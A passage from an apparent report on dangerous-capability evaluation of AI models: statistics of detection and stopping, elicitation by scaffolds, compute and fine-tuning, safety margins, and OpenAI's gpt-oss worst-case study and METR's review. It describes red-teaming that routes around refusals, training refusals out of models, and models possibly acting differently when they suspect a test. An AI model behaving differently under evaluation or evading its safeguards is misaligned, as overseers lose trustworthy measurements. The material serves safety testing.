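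The rules are especially clear for drugs that might lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and reset. A longer interval can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm, and regulators worry about an increase of around 5 milliseconds. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022), a company that wants to rely on a study that found no such increase should also give some volunteers a drug known to cause one. If the study fails to detect the known drug's effect, it is only weak evidence that the new drug has no effect.

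The control drug's known effect should also be close to the size that regulators worry about. A study that detects a 20-millisecond increase from the control drug might still miss a 5-millisecond increase. EMA suggests looking at hours when the control drug's effect is weaker to see whether the study can detect a small change.

An AI developer needs a similar match. Suppose it wants to show that a new model is below OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, and it checks its test on GPT-6 Astra, which reached the Critical level. The test will probably detect Astra's ability but could still miss a model barely above High. A model barely above High would be a better control. Astra with fewer tools and less computing time might also be better, if the developer can establish that this version only just reaches High.

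When a trial has no such control, FDA allows a company to show instead that similar past trials regularly detected the effect and that it ran the new trial in the same way. This doesn't work for illnesses such as depression, where effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo. A test for a capability that no model has shown has neither a control nor a history of detections, so evaluators can only guess its detection rate.

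Kaur writes that AI developers routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on those models. Even a published rate would overstate how well the tests work on a new model if that model, unlike the control, behaves differently when it suspects a test.

The team's true success rate is also uncertain after only a few runs. If a team succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against the control, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 61%. At that rate, the developer would need six failed campaigns against the new model, rather than three, to get the ratio below 1/100.

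### Stopping early

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi define absence as a rate below a preset threshold and use a one-sided test. The developer may conclude that the model is below the threshold only if a model exactly at the threshold would rarely have produced so few harmful answers. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of error, a model can pass with no harmful answers in 299 attempts, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628.

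The developer has to choose one of these test sizes before it starts. Suppose it instead runs 299 attempts, extends the test to 473 if the model fails, and then to 628 if it fails again. A model with a rate of exactly 1% has a 9.3% chance of passing at some point, almost twice the stated risk. Each further extension raises that chance.

A short test also fails many models that are below the threshold. A model whose true rate of harmful answers is 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without giving one. If a rule allowed only this test, critics who say that nobody could meet the burden of proof would have a point. The developer can avoid the problem by planning a longer test that tolerates a few harmful answers, although it will cost more.

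In a sequential test, testers update the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stop when it crosses an upper or lower limit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent, with the same guarantees.

A related method treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose an auditor starts with $1 and bets that the model's harm rate is below 1%. Every harmless answer increases her money by about 0.9%, and every harmful one reduces it by 90%. If the rate is 1% or more, these bets don't make money on average, and there is at most a 5% chance that she will ever reach $20, so she can clear the model as soon as she does. Without any harmful answers, this takes 332 attempts, 33 more than the fixed test, and one harmful answer adds about 254. In return, she can look at the results after every attempt and continue for as long as she likes.

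Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, extend such bets to auditors who choose each question based on the previous answers, as red teams do. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. But they prove that passing the audit shows a model has no weak spot only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find one that existed. Their guarantee also covers only weak spots that make up more than a chosen share of all inputs, so it might not cover a single unusual phrase that unlocks a dangerous answer.

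### Testing many capabilities

If a developer runs ten tests, each with a 5% risk of false clearance, on a model that has all ten capabilities, the model has a 40% chance of wrongly passing at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each of the ten gets 0.5%. At a threshold of 1%, the developer then needs 528 clean attempts per capability instead of 299. The Simes correction, which considers all the results together, is usually less demanding.

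A developer needs to correct for running multiple tests if it acts on each result separately. If it drops its biology safeguards when the biology test is clean, and its cyber safeguards when the cyber test is clean, each test adds another chance of dropping safeguards the model needs. The developer doesn't need the correction if it releases the model only when all ten tests are clean. A model with any of the capabilities would then be released only if the test for that capability missed it, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

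Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. They have in mind studies that look for evidence of danger, so their recommendation is compatible with the stricter advice. A correction makes any finding harder to reach, which can endanger the public in those studies but protects it in studies that look for evidence of safety.

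### When the test subjects are people

The most direct way to test whether a model helps novices is to compare novices who have it with novices who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them had internet access, and half also had the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

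The difference was not statistically significant, but AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with AI completed the step, which suggests that AI helped a little.

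*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a better way to support a claim of no effect. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data rule out effects that large. For example, patients with back pain start to feel "slightly better" when their pain falls by 9 points on a 100-point scale, according to *Making 'null effects' informative*. If a trial shows that a treatment changes pain by less than that, doctors can consider its effect zero for practical purposes. No statistical test can show that the effect is exactly zero, just as no search can show that a model has no dangerous prompt.

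An ordinary equivalence test checks for effects in both directions, but for safety only the upper limit matters. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase in people's performance as an example of a worrying effect, and they want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. The trial by Hong and colleagues rules out a fivefold increase in the success rate, because its upper limit is 2.6, but not a doubling. The same data could therefore clear a model under one standard but not another. The developer or regulator has to set the standard before the trial, because otherwise it could see an upper limit of 2.6 and decide that only a tripling matters.

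Ratios also become unstable when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. If nobody in the control group finishes and one person with AI does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model makes a new kind of attacker possible, and so as a reason for the highest scrutiny, but the one participant who finished may have been lucky.

### Which test, and which rate?

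All these calculations assume that the test resembles the danger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, a statistically clear gain. In the laboratory trial, however, AI made no clear difference to how many participants finished. Statistics can show how reliable each result is, but not which task is more like building a weapon. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

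Test prompts can also differ from real ones. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 requests from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This is little evidence about attackers' prompts, since the sample came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Angell and colleagues found that even small, innocent changes to a question's wording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

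The share of harmful answers is also the wrong measure when an attacker needs only one. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful questions. It gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when asked each question once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when asked each 10,000 times.

For a persistent attacker, the relevant rate is the share of whole campaigns that succeed. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 5%, a developer needs 59 independent campaigns to fail in a row. Three failures were enough in Kaur's example only because it allowed for two kinds of model, one against which 90% of campaigns succeed and one against which apparently 10% do. If 30% of campaigns would succeed against a model, three in a row would still fail about a third of the time. Few developers will pay for 59 expert campaigns, so a decision to clear a model will usually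 depend on how hard a handful of teams tried.

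## What counts as a best effort to draw out a capability?

Assuming for now that the model isn't hiding anything, and so does as well as it can when set up properly, a best effort is a search for the right set-up. Two teams can each spend a month on the same model and find nothing dangerous, but one may have typed questions into the public product while the other used a version that never refuses, connected it to specialist software and trained it further on the task. A reviewer therefore needs to know which methods the team tried, how much effort it put into each, and why it stopped.

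### Gains without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) was an early attempt to compare these methods. It collected published results on techniques such as asking a model to reason step by step, and converted each into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing power *C* does as well with the technique as a model trained with *C*′ does without it, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

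Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. In one case, researchers trained a model to grade answers to maths problems, generated 100 answers to each problem and submitted the one with the highest grade. With this method, a small model did better than an unaided model that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train. Training the grader took about 0.05% as much computation as the original training, although each submitted answer took about 200 times as much as a single ungraded answer.

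Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single estimate, and couldn't tell how far the gains from different techniques would add up. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models, so the figures don't measure how much is left to gain in 2026.

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much capability remained to be drawn out after a developer had done its own work. It built agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate roughly how large a safety margin should be. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, OpenAI's own later training raised performance by 26 percentage points, while METR's further work on prompts and tools produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance.

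### From cheap methods to expensive ones

The cheapest method is to have the model try again. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with a freely downloadable model, eight hours on a single AI chip, costing less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. The model solved 58% of a set of hacking exercises written for high-school students on one try. The best method within the attacker's budget raised that to above 80% by having the model revise its own instructions after each failure, which worked better than simply repeating the attempt.

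Part of this gain comes from counting a success on any of several tries. That is fair if the attacker can start again and can tell when an attack has worked, but not if the target locks the account after three failures. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that resubmitting answers raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they weren't. Checking a laboratory protocol can take weeks, so repeated attempts probably help a would-be bioterrorist less than a hacker.

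Better scaffolds take more human work, and the choice of scaffold can change a model's score. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark of assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points depending on the scaffold, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. One scaffold also had different tools, which may explain some of the gap. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

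Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared public results for 18 models and found that changing the scaffold sometimes gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. But a scaffold that helped one model could make another perform worse. They advise anyone measuring a model's maximum ability to try several scaffolds and keep the best result.

Testers can also let the model work for longer by raising the limit on the tokens it can use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this on hacking tasks with the security lab Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, estimated that the best models could complete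 80% of hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and 80% of tasks that take 14 hours when given 50 million.

AISI had kept the 2.5 million limit in its published trend partly because, without it, the models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate these times. Evaluators may therefore have good reason to use a restrictive test to compare models, but its scores are a poor basis for concluding that a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

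Outside cybersecurity, more computing time sometimes adds very little. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, gave six models much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
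| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, so there was less capability left to find. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computing time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

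None of this helps much if the model refuses the task. A developer can remove refusals fairly easily, since it controls the training that produced them, but practice has varied. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR AI, OpenAI reported results for its o1 model with and without safeguards, Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards.

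Outsiders usually can't take this step. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5 passed 22% of the time, slightly behind the older GPT-5.5, because Anthropic's safeguards interfered. The score therefore badly understated the model's ability.

The most demanding step is to train the model on the dangerous task itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This need not be expensive, since Davidson and colleagues found that extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Wei and colleagues trained their model on just 33 of its own successful attempts, and it got better at exercises it hadn't seen. When they trained it for longer, its attempts became more alike, so it gained less from many tries.

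Training is a strong test because evaluators no longer have to think of the right prompt. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues that a developer has a better safety case if a capability still doesn't appear after reinforcement learning. If the capability does appear, the result is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. The difference hardly matters for a model with published weights, but for one that stays on the developer's servers, the result may overstate what an attacker could get from it.

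Developers sometimes already have a stronger version of a model. One participant in the discussion of *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* pointed out that companies have internal versions specialised for particular fields and don't seem to test them. Testing these versions would cost far less than building new ones.

### What specialists add

Expert red-teaming can test either a model's safeguards or its underlying capability. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test of safeguards, in which four AISI experts tried to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they turned to an algorithm they had built for the purpose. To test capability, a developer gives specialists a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and they judge whether its help would be useful.

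Specialists can correct test results that overstate or understate a model's danger. They noticed overstated danger in the cases of ChatGPT Agent's serious mistakes and the missing protections in Astra's test browser. In other cases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to draw out greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had measured. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also wants experts to help choose what to test by identifying the steps of a dangerous project that are hardest for an attacker.

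The role the experts are allowed to play matters as much as who they are. The experts in the Astra tests only supervised, so the result showed what the model could do almost alone. A skilled attacker would contribute ideas and might get further.

There is no standard for how long to spend drawing out a capability, and hours are a poor measure of the effort. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, ran a hacking contest for the nonprofit Palisade Research, with $7,500 in prizes for the AI teams. Of the seven AI agents that entered, four solved 19 of the 20 challenges. One of those four had taken its team about 500 hours to build, and another had taken 17. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its own earlier agent would solve about half the challenges, but that agent solved 14, as did one other.

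The spread was much wider in a second contest with 62 challenges, where the four AI agents solved 20, 5, 3 and 2. The three low scores came from Palisade's agents. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with an outside machine, which Palisade had not designed its software to handle. The agents may have run on different models, so elicitation may not explain the whole spread. Still, if Palisade had been the only tester, it might have put the best AI score at 5 out of 62.

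A small trial run might have caught this problem. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (AISI, July 2025) asks AISI's researchers to do one. They also set a baseline, so they can tell whether a method improved anything, and avoid tuning the set-up on the questions they will later use to score it. They fix gross failures such as broken tools, and record both the methods that worked and those that didn't. AISI still describes elicitation as "part science, part craft".

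These records would be most useful if developers published them. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that a developer publish each capability score as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. A reviewer could then see, for example, that the developer had tried only one scaffold.

### When can testers stop?

A fixed attacker budget is the simplest stopping rule. The developer decides which attackers it is worried about, estimates what they could spend, and stops testing once testers with at least equal skill have spent that much. At AISI's average of $10 a run, a budget of $50,000 pays for about 5,000 long attempts. But the developer has to state the budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for linking its elicitation to attackers' resources, and asked for more detail on the resources it assumed they had.

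Such a clearance goes out of date as prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues write that the price of a given level of AI performance typically falls about tenfold a year. Some of that comes from newer models, so the cost of running any one model probably falls more slowly. But if it did fall tenfold, after a year a $50,000 test would cover only attackers with up to $5,000. The developer can allow for this by spending more than the attacker at the start, or by giving the clearance an expiry date.

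Another rule is to continue until extra effort stops helping. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers raise the number of attempts and steps until the score levels off, and show that it has. McFadyen and colleagues define "levelled off" precisely. Write *y*(*B*) for the score with the full budget *B*, and calculate

*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log<sub>10</sub> 2.

Testers can estimate *g*, the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would add to the score at the current pace, and treat the curve of score against budget as flat if *g* is below 1. If the last doubling of the budget raised the score from 60% to 60.2%, *g* is about 0.7 and testers can stop. If it raised the score from 60% to 63%, *g* is about 10 and they should continue. On AISI's set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so testers following this rule would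 have needed a larger budget.

The rule is least reliable when a model scores zero, which is the result that matters most here. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Anyone who counted only completed attacks would have seen a flat line at zero up to that point, and might have stopped at 20 million. AISI also counts how many of the attack's 32 steps a model completes, which can show progress long before the first full success.

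Testers can also work out beforehand whether a token budget gives the model a realistic chance at a task. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A model that fails at a week-long project after 50 million tokens probably failed because it ran out of tokens. At the prices AISI paid, a billion tokens would cost very roughly $200 to $1,200, so most developers can afford a fairer test.

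Two other rules suit different purposes. Irregular suggests using the budget at which the cost per success is lowest, but testers who have had no successes can't calculate it. The tool in AISI's *Optimal stopping* ends a test once the score is precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in one typical evaluation. But a precise score can still be far below what a better scaffold would achieve.

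Petrov and Volkov favour prizes for drawing out overlooked capabilities. If a developer offers a large prize and nobody claims it, that is some evidence that the capability isn't there, but only if able people tried. Palisade invited nine startups that specialise in AI hacking, but none took part and most never replied. A developer could publish who entered, and offer a second prize for something the model is known to be able to do. If nobody claims the second prize either, the contest has failed as a test. Prizes are a poor way to test for biological weapons capabilities, because contestants would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and a winning entry would itself be dangerous.

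### Has anyone tried the right method?

Critics can object, with good evidence, that a flat curve shows only that one method has stopped helping. On HealthBench, where larger budgets added almost nothing, letting models revise and resubmit their answers raised the success rate by about 14 points. GPT-4 Turbo's gains on buffer overflows in Project Naptime likewise depended on better tools, and extra attempts with the old tools might never have matched those gains. Testers also can't assume that a curve for one kind of task holds for a related one. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), models kept improving at hacking challenges as their budgets grew, but the strongest models were close to their best at investigating attacks after about 20 tool calls.

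The objection is right about any single method, but it gets weaker as testers try methods that differ from one another. Suppose they try better prompts, three scaffolds, ten times the computing time and training on the task, and the scores all level off at about the same low level. To unlock the capability, an attacker would have to find a method unlike all of these that a skilled team could not find. An attacker with $50,000 and six months is unlikely to succeed. Success is much more likely if the model's weights are published, because thousands of people will keep trying to improve it for years.

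Safety margins are meant to cover capabilities that a best effort fails to draw out. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer" that would trigger protective measures at capability levels below the dangerous one. A developer can't show that its margin is large enough for a new model, because nobody knows what capabilities later users will draw out. But the developer can check how well the same margin would have worked on older models.

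### Testing the margin against the record

In principle, one can check the margin by comparing each older model's official score at release with the best score anyone later got from it on the same test. If the later score exceeds the official score plus the margin, the margin was too small. The share of models for which this happened is an estimate of how often the margin fails.

Here is an invented example with a margin of 20 points and a danger line of 70:

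| Model | Official score | With margin | Decision at release | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | Cleared | 22 |
| B | 30 | 50 | Cleared | 41 |
| C | 45 | 65 | Cleared | 68 |
| D | 48 | 68 | Cleared | 74 |
| E | 55 | 75 | Safeguards | 60 |

Later testers exceeded the margin on two of the five models, C and D. Only D was a false clearance, because C stayed below the line. On the evidence so far, E didn't need the safeguards it got. A margin of 26 would have prevented the false clearance of D, but it would also have required safeguards on C. Officials and developers could argue about whether that trade is worthwhile, which is much more useful than arguing about whether a model might have unmeasured capabilities.

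Five models are far too few to establish how often the margin fails. As with expert campaigns, the margin would have to hold for 59 models in a row for a developer to be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. No company has that many comparable models, so several companies would have to pool their results.

Nobody appears to have published such a count, although some of the work has been done. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs, and checked whether each difference was larger than chance would explain. This design is nearly right, but Epoch was repeating a standard test, not trying to get the most out of each model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) measures how far academic papers fall behind the best models and methods of their time, which is a different gap because many papers test old models.

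We can't estimate how often a margin would fail from the famous cases, because people write about them for their large gains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot, according to a study that Starace cites. A margin of 20 points would have been too small there and for GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflows. Researchers often don't publish results like METR's small gain, which might have been chance, but a fair count would have to include them.

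A fair count would also have to compare scores for the same model, tested in the same way. Petrov and Volkov report that Palisade raised GPT-4o's score on a hacking benchmark from 40% to 92% in five weeks. But the 40% comes from a 2023 paper, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so some of the gain probably came from using a newer model. Epoch AI points out that evaluators implement even simple benchmarks differently. Later scores may be too high if the answers have leaked onto the internet, or too low if people stopped working on the older model when the next one came out. Tests for the most dangerous capabilities are often secret, so only the developer or a government institute could do the count.

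Past gaps may also be a poor guide to the size of the next one. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing time than older ones. Among models released over the past year, the length of hacking tasks they can complete has grown about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A margin that covered every 2024 model could therefore be too small for one released in 2026. A developer that relies on past gaps should give the most weight to its latest models and recalculate the margin with each release.

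## Has any developer rebutted such a presumption, and how well?

OpenAI has come closest to rebutting such a presumption, with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released on 5 August 2025. The standard version scored below the company's thresholds for High capability, which would ordinarily have been enough. But once the weights were public, OpenAI could not add safeguards or cut off access. It therefore presumed that attackers could train the model up to High in biology or cybersecurity, and tried to rebut this by doing the training itself. The resulting model did not reach High, and OpenAI published the weights. A laboratory trial with novices and an argument by Google DeepMind about scheming tested similar presumptions, but neither led as directly to a release.

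### Training a model to be dangerous

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker OpenAI had in mind as someone who has strong machine-learning skills, can collect specialist data and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's own researchers acted as this attacker and used the company's best training methods, which means few real attackers could have done better at the time.

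Improving the model differs from building one more in the skill required than in the money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that is about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum.

The researchers first trained the model further, rewarding it for answering dangerous requests until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they then trained it on specialist tasks that included researching questions with a web browser and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

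They compared the biology version with human experts and with o3, at the time one of OpenAI's strongest models, in a version that doesn't refuse:

| Biology test | Experts' score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above |
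| ProtocolQA: fixing errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below | Below |

The released model had scored zero on the long written answers because it refused every question. Removing the refusals and improving its browsing accounted for most of the gains in biology. Even after training on protocols with deliberate errors, the model remained worse than experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. The researchers also had it answer the same questions many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't help.

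Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking exercises, the trained model's improvement could have been due to chance, and it scored three points lower than o3. On five simulated networks, which require a whole attack rather than a single exploit, every model scored zero without hints.

Both gpt-oss and o3 scored zero on that test, so it can't show which is more capable. The zero is still some evidence that gpt-oss was below High, since OpenAI expected a security professional to complete all five attacks. But Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss often failed for mundane reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too early. Better software around the model might fix some of these problems, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs was simple.

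They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional exercises. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably could not.

### From o3 to High

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even after this training. Much of the case for biology rests on a comparison:

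1. The trained gpt-oss is no more capable than o3.
2. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High.
3. So the trained gpt-oss is below High.

This has the same structure as Anthropic's case for giving Claude Haiku 4.5 lighter protections, and it fails if OpenAI was wrong about o3.

The first step holds on most of OpenAI's own tests. But SecureBio ran four more, and the trained model's average on those was about the same as o3's. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their results are uncertain by several percentage points, so "about the same as o3" describes the biology evidence better than "below o3".

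That matters because o3 was close to High. It had already beaten experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High 19 days before it released gpt-oss, although ChatGPT Agent performed much like o3. OpenAI was therefore presuming that one model was High while clearing another that was probably only slightly less capable.

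The two decisions are consistent if High lies just above o3, but they leave little room for error. OpenAI had already closed much of the elicitation gap by training gpt-oss on the dangerous tasks, so it could justify a smaller safety margin, but it didn't state one.

Some other evidence doesn't depend on o3. Both protocol tests measure whether a model can work out what went wrong in an experiment. If a novice can't make a biological weapon without help doing this, a model that does it worse than experts is probably below High. This inference fails if the novice can get the help elsewhere.

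Wallace and colleagues list several ways they might have underestimated what attackers could do. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, such as finding unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data, and an attacker might put it back. To check how much the filtering mattered, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had seen roughly twice as much of some kinds of biology data. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well, so restoring the data probably wouldn't give an attacker a quick gain.

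### Compared with what people could already download

OpenAI also examined whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already get, by comparing it with three open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The trained gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. The researchers hadn't trained the other models for biology, so an attacker could probably have got more out of them, which makes the contribution of gpt-oss look even smaller.

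Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during OpenAI's study, and gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance without them. A developer that relies on this comparison can therefore strengthen its case by waiting for competitors to release their models.

The comparison can also clear a long series of models one at a time, even if no one would have accepted their combined increase in risk. If ten developers each release a model that scores three points higher than the last, each can call its own contribution small, but attackers end up with a model 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. The conclusion in the abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* changed slightly in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They originally wrote that the results had contributed to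 the decision to release the model, but in the new version they write that the results led them to believe "the net new harm" was limited.

### What METR was able to check

In October 2025, METR published a review of the study's method. It had submitted 17 recommendations before the release, six of them urgent. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out anything like an eight-week laboratory trial, however useful.

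METR didn't repeat the experiments or give an opinion on whether OpenAI should publish the weights. When it made its recommendations, the results it had seen were for o4-mini, which OpenAI had tried the method on first. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review before publication. METR writes that this didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one.

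The review improved the study. METR had asked for more checks on ProtocolQA because o3's place below High seemed to depend on that test. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. OpenAI also added the training on faulty protocols, reported how often the model refused, and stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have. The outside reviewers also suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed.

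OpenAI and METR appear to disagree about how much of this advice OpenAI took. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang). It acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR writes in its review that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's own 17 recommendations, but the model card doesn't contain that figure. METR's table adds up to eight of 17, including five of the six urgent ones. METR considers the sixth partly addressed, and counting it would bring the total to nine.

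Even then, the totals are inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, including six of the 12 urgent ones, the other reviewers made five recommendations, which can't include the remaining six urgent ones. METR and OpenAI must have divided up or labelled the recommendations differently. On either count, OpenAI acted on about half of the recommendations and most of the urgent ones.

METR considered one item only partly addressed, and it is the most important one for judging the result. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but wouldn't share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

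If OpenAI's undisclosed rule is that a model is High only if it beats experts on every test, then o3 and gpt-oss were both below High. If the rule is three tests out of four, o3 was already High on the original set, and comparing gpt-oss with it doesn't show that gpt-oss is below High. OpenAI may well have chosen a sensible rule and kept to it, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

### Novices in a laboratory

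Anyone can download gpt-oss, so outsiders could check the main finding by training the model themselves and seeing whether they beat OpenAI's scores. Newer evidence about o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison, is mixed.

According to a post for METR (2026), o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. o3 was also one of the models available in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which novices with AI beat experts on three of the four computer-based task sets with expert scores. If the High threshold depended only on answering questions, o3 would be a poor example of a model below it.

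But OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices in practice, and the trial by Hong and colleagues comes closer to measuring that. Its participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and the list they chose materials from included irrelevant ones. Earlier public trials of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

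The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, and 5.2% of the people with AI completed them, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These results make it unlikely that AI raised the success rate by more than about 7 percentage points. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted a gain of 15 points, from 12% to 27%, so the null result ruled out the effect they expected.

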